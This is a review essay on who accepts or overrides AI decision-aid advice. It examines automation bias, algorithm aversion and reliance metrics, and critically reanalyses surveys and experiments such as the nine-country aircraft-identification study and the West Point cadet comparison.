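# Who overrides AI advice: the effects of expertise, rank and prior experience with AI

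## What deference to a machine is, and how it is measured

A decision-support system, or aid, is software that gives a person a recommendation they may accept or reject. Doctors use aids to check prescriptions, lenders use them to assess applicants, and armed forces use them to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command reportedly used in the war against Iran to give senior commanders targeting information in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) notes that policymakers often want a person in the loop as a last defence against the software's errors. Yet people accept some wrong recommendations and reject some right ones. This report examines whether a person's skill at the task, earlier experience with AI and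 position in a hierarchy help predict which of these mistakes they make.

Suppose a captain in a targeting cell looks at a drone image of a truck beside a warehouse and judges the truck to be a civilian fuel tanker. An AI aid classifies it as a missile launcher, and her screen shows that the colonel who runs the cell has already approved that classification. She defers if she changes her answer to match the aid's, and overrides the aid if she keeps her own. The colonel's approval is an endorsement, meaning a superior's visible approval of a machine's output before a subordinate has judged it. If she defers, her final answer alone will not show whether the aid or the colonel led her to change it.

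### Four outcomes

Whether the captain should defer depends on what the truck is. The advice can be right or wrong, and the captain can follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Error in the direction of algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error in the direction of automation bias | Appropriate reliance |

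Automation bias is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an aid's advice when the aid is accurate enough to follow. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues, whose participants identified aircraft with the help of an aid, applied these labels trial by trial, coding automation bias every time someone switched to a wrong recommendation. This is workable, but it can count sound decisions as bias. Suppose an aid is right 95 times in 100, its user is right 60 times in 100, and the user cannot tell which five recommendations are wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that when errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to always follow the better performer. A user who does so will follow five wrong recommendations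 without making a mistake of judgement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the label for aversion is similarly loose, since a person who keeps a wrong answer against right advice may distrust the software or may just feel sure of the answer.

Raw counts of the four outcomes can also mislead, because most aids are right more often than wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right in exactly 75% of cases. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, or 30.5% in total. As a result, they got 63.9% of their answers right, when following every recommendation would have given them 75%. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Participants overrode about 28% of the right recommendations and 39% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability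 to tell the two apart, but not enough to make up for the right advice they rejected.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, and missing something because the aid did not flag it is an error of omission. If the aid had failed to flag a real launcher, for example, the captain might never have opened the image. Both errors count as automation bias, but a person can avoid only the first by overriding the aid, because in the second there is no recommendation to reject.

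Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured the two separately. They gave 120 senior medical students nine simulated patients, each with a list of medicines that contained one dangerous prescription. In some scenarios the software flagged the dangerous medicine. In others it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one, and in the rest it did no checking. Without any checking, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, but when the software was checking and failed to flag the prescription, it rose to 77.8%. False alarms led students to withhold a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when there was no checking. Students made these errors even though the instructions warned that alerts were occasionally wrong and a drug reference was a click away.

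The students missed nearly half of the errors in the scenarios without checking, so the effect of the faulty aid is the difference of 28.7 points, not the full 77.8%. Experiments that show a recommendation on every trial and count changes of mind cannot detect omission errors, a limit that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

### Trust, reliance and authority

Schemmer and colleagues use the engineers John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and define reliance as behaviour, which an observer can see directly. A person may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance,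 because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A questionnaire in which officers report high trust in AI is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a wrong recommendation.

Authority is a right to decide, and it can produce reliance without trust. A captain who thinks little of the software may still follow it because a colonel is entitled to settle the matter. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that machine outputs can themselves acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules. Kahn and colleagues argue that if senior officers write standing procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm beyond its accuracy, those officers are responsible for the resulting errors, which should not be attributed to operator bias.

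### Measuring a change of mind

For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the captain first estimates a convoy at 40 vehicles, the aid says 60, and she settles on 45, the weight is 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also doesn't account for the true number of vehicles, so the weight is 0.25 whether the convoy has 60 vehicles and she moved too little, or has 40 and she should not have moved at all.

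When people choose between fixed answers, the simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes their first answer after seeing advice. It too does not distinguish following right advice from following wrong advice. Suppose two lieutenants, Adams and Baker, each classify 100 vehicles as military or civilian. Each is right on 70 at first, and the AI aid is right on 80. If their errors are unrelated to the aid's, right advice will contradict a wrong first answer 24 times for each lieutenant, and wrong advice will contradict a right first answer 14 times.

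| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Switches toward right advice (24 chances) | 13 | 3 |
| Switches toward wrong advice (14 chances) | 2 | 12 |
| Switching rate | 15% | 15% |
| Right answers before advice | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers after advice | 81 | 61 |

Adams and Baker switch at the same rate, and both end up agreeing with the aid on 77 vehicles. But Adams gains eleven right answers from the aid, while Baker loses nine. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an aid is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

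Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that distinguishes people like Adams from people like Baker. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches (13 of 24 for Adams, 3 of 24 for Baker). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps that answer (12 of 14 for Adams, 2 of 14 for Baker). The two measures have to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and those who saw advice without explanations scored 29.6% on the first measure and 71.9% on the second. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a general reluctance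 to change one's answer would produce the same numbers.

Definitions of the switching rate also use different denominators. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts switches as a share of initial disagreements only, which would give both lieutenants a rate of 39% (15 of 38) instead of 15%. The choice of denominator matters a lot only when people differ in skill.

### Why skilled people have more chances to be misled

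When a question has only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts a person's first answer only if that answer was right. If the person was also wrong, they and the machine chose the same option. So the more often a person is right unaided, the more often wrong advice will contradict their first answer.

A hypothetical veteran is right on 90 of 100 vehicles and a novice on 60. Both use the same aid, again with unrelated errors, and both yield in half of all disagreements, whoever is right. The veteran disagrees with the aid 18 times when it is wrong and 8 times when it is right, while the novice does so 12 and 32 times. The veteran therefore switches to a wrong answer 9 times and to a right one 4 times, and falls from 90 correct answers to 85. The novice switches to a wrong answer 6 times and to a right one 16 times, and rises from 60 to 70. The veteran switches less often (13% of trials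 against 22%) but commits more errors of automation bias, although the two are equally deferential by construction.

Another common way of counting over-reliance reverses the order of the novice and the veteran. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took what they call the traditional view, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. By that count, the novice over-relies on 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and the veteran on 11. A claim that experts are more or less prone to automation bias than novices is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count was used.

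Dividing by opportunities, as Schemmer and colleagues do, gives both people the same score of 50% and is the fairest of these options, but the comparison is still imperfect. The veteran's right answers include difficult images that the novice got wrong, so the two are resisting bad advice on different cases. An image too blurred for the software to classify correctly may also mislead the veteran, so wrong advice may contradict her less often than the arithmetic suggests. And with three or more possible answers, a person and an aid can both be wrong but give different answers.

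### Expertise, AI exposure and rank

Domain expertise is skill at the task itself, here telling a tanker from a launcher. It is distinct from years of service and from knowledge of AI. AI exposure covers a person's knowledge of AI, what they have heard about it, their use of it and their training in it. A person can have much of one and little of another. Kahn and colleagues score three parts separately: knowledge by two quiz questions, familiarity by whether respondents had heard or read about AI, and experience by programming, use of AI applications and technical degrees. Rank is formal position in a hierarchy, with the authority and the risk of sanction that go with it. Expertise, AI exposure and rank may each be a moderator of the effect of machine advice on a decision, meaning that it changes the effect's size or direction.

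Expertise, rank and prior experience with AI tend to change together over a career. Compared with a lieutenant, a colonel is older, has practised military judgement for longer, spends less time at the screen and trained under a different syllabus, perhaps before the aid existed. She also has less to fear from contradicting a colleague. If colonels override more often than lieutenants, any of these differences could be the reason, and some may have opposite effects. For example, long experience could make a colonel more confident in her own reading of the screen, while time away from it has made her less skilled at reading it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that mid- and late-career officers may differ in either direction from the cadets in their study, because of age, life experience, training and education.

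To separate the effects of expertise, rank and prior experience with AI, a study has to measure skill by unaided performance on the same task, since years of service are a poor proxy, and measure AI exposure on its own scale. Mishra and colleagues did something similar in their car study, using separate questions on knowledge of cars, familiarity with AI and propensity to trust automation. The sample also needs people with unusual combinations of attributes, such as highly skilled lieutenants and colonels who are out of practice, because statistical adjustment can't separate the effects without them. The experimenter must control whether the advice is right or wrong, and participants should commit to an answer before they see it. However, people may cling to an answer they have just given, and Schoeffer and colleagues observe that in much real work people see the recommendation from the start.

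Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer in this way, but 20 also recruited lay people or crowd workers, who have no rank and usually little skill at the task. Rank is the hardest attribute to study because experimenters cannot assign it at random. They can, however, randomise how rank bears on a decision by varying whether a colonel has endorsed the recommendation and whether she will see who disagreed. If captains of equal skill switch to the same wrong answer more often when the colonel has endorsed it, the difference is the effect of her endorsement. The switching that still occurs without her endorsement shows the software's own influence.

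## Nine thousand people identifying aircraft: AI familiarity and deference

Unlike rank, exposure to AI varies among ordinary adults, so researchers can study it in large public surveys. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They concluded that deference to AI follows an inverted U, with people who have a little exposure to AI deferring more than people with none or a lot. Their data give some support for the rise in deference as exposure increases from none to a little, and much less for the fall at higher exposure.

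### The experiment

Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance and fielded the survey in 2022. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's by checking the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first completed five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and then five harder, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see every feature clearly.

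In each test round, participants gave a first answer, then usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or "still undergoing testing". In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, using equal numbers of right-advice and wrong-advice conditions, so even the algorithm described as extensively tested was right only about half the time.

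Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When there are two possible answers and the advice is right half the time, it contradicts a person's first answer half the time, however skilled the person is. If participants changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they switched to the advised answer in nearly half of those cases.

Participants switched most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst, but when it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched in more than 25% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

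### A theory about beginners

Horowitz and Kahn based their main hypothesis on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding by psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. Under their hypothesis, people who have barely heard of AI are wary of it. Those who have read a few articles and used a few applications feel that they understand it, and trust it too much. As they learn more, they discover its limits, and their trust comes to match its accuracy.

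Horowitz and Kahn placed people on this path using an AI background index, which combines scores for familiarity, experience and knowledge. Kahn and colleagues later reused these scores, with small changes, at West Point. The familiarity score runs from never having heard of AI to formal education or research in it. The experience score depends partly on whether a person recognises that applications such as translation sites and search engines use AI. One of the two knowledge questions asks for the types of AI. The right answer is supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and it appears among decoys such as "signal learning".

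The quiz proved very hard. Only 25 of the 9,000 or so respondents got both questions fully right, so Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge half the weight of the other two scores:

$$\text{AI background} = 0.4 \times \text{familiarity} + 0.4 \times \text{experience} + 0.2 \times \text{knowledge}$$

This index is a poor match for the Dunning-Kruger effect, which concerns the gap between what people think they know and what they do know. The index adds the two together. A person who scores 0.5 on familiarity, 0.5 on experience and 0 on the quiz therefore has the same AI background score, 0.4, as a person who scores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, though only the first resembles an overconfident beginner. A more direct test would compare each person's own rating of their understanding with their quiz score.

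The theory also requires the overconfidence to be about AI in particular, because people who overrate their own ability to recognise aircraft should override the advice more often.

### Testing the curve

For the rounds with AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn estimated how the probability of switching changes with each score, holding age, gender, education, country and other factors constant.

| Score | Switching at the lowest value | At the peak | At the highest value |
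|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These percentages come from logistic regressions, which model the logarithm of the odds of switching. For the whole index, with *p* as the probability of switching, *B* as AI background and *c* standing for everything else in the model, the equation is:

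$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289B - 1.547B^2$$

Switching rises with *B* at first because the coefficient on *B* is positive, and later falls because the coefficient on *B*² is negative. It peaks where the two effects balance, at *B* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42.

Few respondents scored that high. The median was about 0.20, and three quarters scored below about 0.31. If the scores followed a bell curve with the reported mean of 0.23 and standard deviation of 0.15, only about one person in nine would be above the peak. For most of the sample, therefore, predicted switching rises with the score, but at a slowing rate. The rise is also small, at about one percentage point between the median and a score of 0.31.

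When Horowitz and Kahn plotted average switching without controls, it peaked near the middle of the sample, at an index score of around 0.2, then fell and levelled out above about 0.31. At least a quarter of the respondents scored between 0.2 and 0.42. For this group, the plot shows less switching with more AI exposure, whereas the regression shows more.

The 16% at the top of the index is also an extrapolation. Given the coefficients and a starting point of 20%, the equation reaches 16% only at an index score of about 1, and nobody scored above 0.90. At 0.90 it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The knowledge curve has respondents at its far end, but only the 25 people with perfect quiz scores. With ten rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, they made only about 110 relevant decisions.

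A significant squared term does not by itself establish an inverted U. Suppose switching rose from 20% to 25% over the lower part of the index and then stayed at 25%. A quadratic curve cannot level off, so one fitted to these data would have a negative squared term and could show a fall at the far end that never happened. The two-lines test avoids this problem by splitting respondents at a break point and fitting a separate straight line to each side. An inverted U requires a clear rise on the left and a clear fall on the right. Researchers need to choose the break point by a rule set in advance, because otherwise they could search for one that gives the result they want. They also need to account for the correlation between one person's ten answers, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their own regressions.

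Missing answers also cast some doubt on the rising side of the curve. The regressions on AI background use 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice. They control for political ideology and attitudes to AI, and many respondents lacked a score on one or both. People who answer "I don't know" to questions about AI probably have less exposure to it than average, so the analysis may exclude many of the people needed to estimate the low end of the curve.

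The results on attitudes are hard to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn measured attitudes with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting", and concluded that people with more positive views of AI are more likely to follow its advice. But in the regression that uses the full index, the AI-sentiment variable has a negative coefficient (-0.274), so higher scores go with less switching. This fits the conclusion if high scores mean hostile views. If they mean favourable views, enthusiasts deferred slightly less than sceptics with the same AI background. The sentiment coefficient is significant at the 5% level only in the regression that uses familiarity in place of the full index.

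### Influence and error

Horowitz and Kahn's curve plots the switching rate, so it shows how much the advice influenced people. A higher point does not necessarily mean more automation bias.

Much of the switching was probably reasonable. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to adopt the answer of an algorithm described as extensively tested. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not check the advice by eye. They excluded those rounds when they measured automation bias in the West Point repeat, and found no significant relation between AI background and following wrong advice.

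Horowitz and Kahn found that among participants who had scored below 60% in practice, those with more AI background made better switches. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than changed a right answer to a wrong one, rose with AI background from around 50% to nearly 70%. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that people with more exposure use the aid better.

But a person who switches blindly can get the same score. Because the advice was right half the time, the share of blind switches that help equals the share of first answers that were wrong. If someone's first answer is wrong in 70% of rounds, 70% of their switches will be corrections, even if they cannot tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, would rule this out.

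### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which the less people knew about AI, the keener they generally were to use it. Six of the studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions, which can distinguish between levels of knowledge much better than a two-question quiz.

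In one study, 234 undergraduates took the test and then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to submitting its text unchanged. Students with lower scores were willing to hand over more of the work. In another, 1,006 Americans rated on a seven-point scale whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as designing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. Each extra right answer on the 25-question test went with a shift of 0.10 points towards the human.

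Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. They argue that people who do not know how software can write a joke without having a sense of humour are more awed by the result, and so more drawn to it. The explanation has to account for why they are drawn to AI even though, in a further study, people with lower scores also considered it less capable and feared it more. The evidence is correlational because the researchers measured literacy but did not try to change it, so they cannot show that teaching people about AI would make them less receptive.

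The last study by Tully and colleagues is the most relevant to the aircraft task. They randomly assigned people to consider either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or related tasks that do not, such as checking an article's sources. Each additional correct answer on the literacy test was associated with 0.12 points less preference for AI for tasks like writing the editorial, but 0.08 points more for tasks like checking sources.

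Matching an aircraft's wings and tail to a guide is much closer to checking sources than to writing an editorial, so Tully and colleagues' results would suggest that people who know more about AI should be more willing to use it for this task. That fits the rising side of Horowitz and Kahn's curve but conflicts with the falling side. The comparison is loose, though, because wanting an AI to do a task is different from giving up one's own answer when an AI disagrees. Tully and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which would not reveal a bend.

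The negative relation between literacy and AI use is less general than the title of Tully and colleagues' paper suggests. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed their study of 401 people who reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The overall pattern held, but it came mainly from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps, which most respondents had never tried. Each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having tried such a tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, literacy was not significantly related to use when Inouzhe Valdes controlled for demographics, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. The relation was significant with Tully and colleagues' controls, so he does not conclude that it is zero.

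### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

When people rate their own AI literacy, the relation is often reversed. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a survey of 934 people in which trust rose with how often they used AI and much more steeply with how AI-literate they considered themselves (standardised coefficients of 0.31 and 0.69). People who trust a tool may use it more and come to feel competent with it, so the survey cannot show which came first.

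*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, measured both reliance and trust. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the AI more, although they trusted its competence less. The paper suggests this may be because self-rated literacy partly reflects confidence.

The difference between tested and claimed knowledge may help to explain Horowitz and Kahn's results. Switching mostly rose with self-reported familiarity, from 19% at the bottom of the scale to 22% at the top, and mostly fell with tested knowledge, from 22% to 16%. An index that combines the two scores could show a hump in switching even if no individual ever goes through a phase of overconfidence. This remains a conjecture because so few people are at the top of the knowledge scale.

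*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) also describes the relation between familiarity and trust as an inverted U, but in a different sense. According to the paper, novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy trust it about as much as they should, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. People's judgement is therefore best in the middle, while reliance keeps rising from novices to heavy users. Horowitz and Kahn claim instead that reliance itself peaks in the middle and that the most experienced people are the best calibrated. An employer who accepted the first account would watch its most frequent users of AI, while one who accepted the second would watch staff who have only just started using it.

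Attitudes to AI may predict errors better than exposure to it does. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Among those who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, these attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics caught more of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting everything. People who favoured automation accepted too many wrong figures. But a person can be sceptical of AI after using it every day or without ever having tried it, so scepticism is not a measure of knowledge.

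### Whether a curve from 2022 still applies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so chatbots like it can have played little part in the AI exposure that Horowitz and Kahn measured that year. Kahn and colleagues still argue that a public sample would behave the same way today. They point out that recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. They also doubt that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much, especially outside the United States, and expect that most people are still at the beginner's stage. Yet they attribute some of their 2025 cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022.

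Their first point is sound, but it concerns the task rather than the people doing it. The second is doubtful. In the usage data that Inouzhe Valdes reanalysed, about two thirds of respondents had used an AI writing assistant in the previous six months. They were an online American sample and probably more technically minded than the general public, but their answers suggest a kind of exposure to AI that hardly existed at the time of the nine-country survey.

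The questions also mean something different now. One item in the experience score is whether a person has used "a chatbot that offers advice or customer support". In 2022 a yes would usually have meant a scripted help window on a company's website, but now it could mean daily conversations with a system that writes essays and code. Having heard about AI in the news no longer distinguishes one respondent from another. A person surveyed in 2022 and another with the same index score in 2026 may therefore have had very different experiences of AI.

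Even if the curve had kept its shape, it would not give a clear forecast. If growing exposure moved the typical person from 0.2 to 0.4 on the index, the regression implies that switching would rise by a little over one percentage point, but the raw plot implies that it would fall.

Participants in 2022 also saw only a one-word verdict with a sentence about testing, whereas a chatbot gives fluent answers that can sound convincing when they are wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who mainly used chatbots to find information were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

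*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments on questions that participants could decline to answer. Although the AI's advice was usually wrong, access to it almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, and they were more confident. Paying for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without access. A difference of five percentage points between people with more and less AI background may matter little compared with an effect like this, which appeared across whole groups of participants.

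## West Point cadets and AI-trained physicians: whether training lowers deference

The people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey had mostly learned about AI on their own. Training is a form of exposure that an organisation can plan. Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training, partly to reduce automation bias.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, where all students receive some instruction in working with AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. The rate of what they call algorithm aversion was almost the same, at 44.4% for the cadets and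 45.1% for the survey group. They concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, possibly because of their training, but no more willing than the survey group to accept correct advice.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the evidence that training was the reason is weak. The finding of equal aversion probably comes from how Kahn and colleagues counted.

### What the percentages count

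Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their percentages appear to be based on all the easier rounds with AI advice. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such rounds. The published percentages use a total of 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the published total is 1,592. Keeping only the disagreements would have removed about half of these rounds, because the advice was randomly right or wrong.

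The 3.9% and 9.0% are therefore shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and following it could not cause an error. The cadets' 20 errors are about 8% of their rounds with wrong advice, and the public's 143 errors are about 18% of theirs. Kahn and colleagues' regression, which uses only those rounds and adjusts for differences between the groups, gives similar probabilities of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

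The same correction gives an impossible rate of aversion, with cadets rejecting right advice in 229 of about 258 rounds (89%). Their first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, yet they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The 229 rounds probably include many in which a cadet gave the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it.

A better estimate needs the accuracy of first answers in the test rounds. Kahn and colleagues do not report it, so this estimate uses practice accuracy, which was 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public. If the cadets were as accurate in the test rounds as in practice, right advice contradicted their first answers in 23% of 258 rounds, or about 59. They switched in the 29 rounds that Kahn and colleagues did not count as aversion, so they rejected the advice in the other 30 or so. The table applies the same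 steps to both groups and both kinds of error, and its figures for real disagreements are estimates.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice** | | |
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice (published) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
| Share of real disagreements | 35% | 10% |
| **Rejected right advice** | | |
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice (published) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
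| Share of rounds with right advice | 90% | 89% |
| Share of real disagreements | 80% | 51% |

After the recalculation, the cadets appear to have rejected right advice that contradicted them much less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this difference, and took the equal published rates as evidence against their hypothesis. The difference in following wrong advice also grows, because wrong advice contradicted the cadets' first answers more often.

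The cadets' 51% is uncertain, however, because it is based on about 59 rounds and assumes an even split between right and wrong advice. If chance had given the cadets ten more rounds with right advice, the estimate would fall to 37%, and with ten fewer it would rise to 67%. Their first answers may also have been less accurate in the test than during practice, since the test had a time limit and partly hidden features. If only 65% of those answers were right, the cadets rejected right advice in about 68% of disagreements. But the two groups would have been equally averse only if their first answers were about equally accurate, which is unlikely given the gap in accuracy during practice.

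Counting helpful and harmful switches requires no guess about first answers. If people switched only when the AI contradicted them, the public corrected about 78 mistakes and made 143 new ones, so the advice left them with fewer right answers. The cadets corrected about 29 mistakes and made 20 new ones. An uneven split between right and wrong advice could easily erase the cadets' small gain, but it is unlikely to explain the public's loss.

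### Whether training explains the gap

Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, and the gap was nearly the same whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. They switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% for the public. (Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.) If instruction in AI had made the cadets more careful, the gap should have been larger with AI advice. The cadets were also less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people, but this cannot explain why they were just as reluctant to follow a human.

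General military training in making decisions might produce this resistance to all advisers, and so might skill. A person who can do the task has good reason to keep an answer no matter who disagrees, whereas the public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing. Effort may also have differed. The cadets were 236 volunteers from the 529 their course director emailed, and they earned a little course credit for finishing the survey.

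The gap between cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy in their regression. But the adjustment is imperfect because five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The regression also covers every round with wrong advice, including those in which the person had already given the same wrong answer. Skilled people disagree with wrong advice more often, which gives them more chances to be misled, but they may yield less often each time they disagree. These effects can cancel out, so the near-zero coefficient on practice accuracy (-0.067, standard error 0.120) does not show that skill was irrelevant.

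AI background had a similarly small coefficient, 0.069, with a standard error of 0.116. If Kahn and colleagues standardised the scores, as seems likely from the size of the standard error, the odds of following wrong advice could be anywhere from 15% lower to 34% higher for each one-standard-deviation rise in AI background. The regression also fits a straight line, so it does not test the inverted U that Horowitz and Kahn proposed.

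That curve doesn't explain the cadets' results either. Kahn and colleagues argue that West Point students are further along it, where trust comes to match accuracy. But the cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, and the fitted curve from 2022 peaks at about 0.42. If the scores are comparable, the cadets were about where people should defer most. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Kahn and colleagues gave the knowledge quiz more weight in the new index and added science and engineering degrees to the experience score. Still, based on the curve, the cadets should have switched slightly more than the public, who averaged 0.25, and they switched far less.

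The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets attended one selective American institution, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were 72% male and the public 43%. The public had answered three years earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. The regression adjusts for sex, but it cannot separate the effect of attending West Point from the effects of country and survey year. Kahn and colleagues also did not compare cadets who had received the AI instruction with cadets who had not.

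One result fits the training explanation better. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The same descriptions made almost no difference to members of the public of similar age (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues connect this to West Point's teaching that confidence in a system should match its accuracy. But both advisers were right about half the time. The cadets responded sensibly to the claim about testing, but it was no guide to accuracy, and a supplier who exaggerates such claims could mislead officers who rely on them.

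Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presented the comparison as a finding about training, reporting that the academy's efforts "seemed to work". In the same article, Horowitz said more cautiously that the results suggest training could be effective and that the cadets' preparation is probably not representative of the wider military.

### Practising with an aid that fails

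Psychologists in Berlin had been running controlled experiments on exposure since the 2000s, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, an automated aid displays a diagnosis and a proposed repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each visible for ten seconds.

In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, reported an experiment with 88 engineering students who had first learned to diagnose the faults without help and passed a test. All of them were told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then worked correctly 5 or 20 times before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before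 followed this final diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Everyone had received the same warning, so the difference is the effect of having seen a failure, but with only eleven errors in total it is barely distinguishable from chance.

The early failure made much less difference to checking. In the two groups that worked with the aid for longest, Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had seen it fail looked up 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Checking did not guarantee a good decision. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings, but five had opened all of them, so a rule requiring operators to open every reading would not have helped those five. Four of the five seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in.

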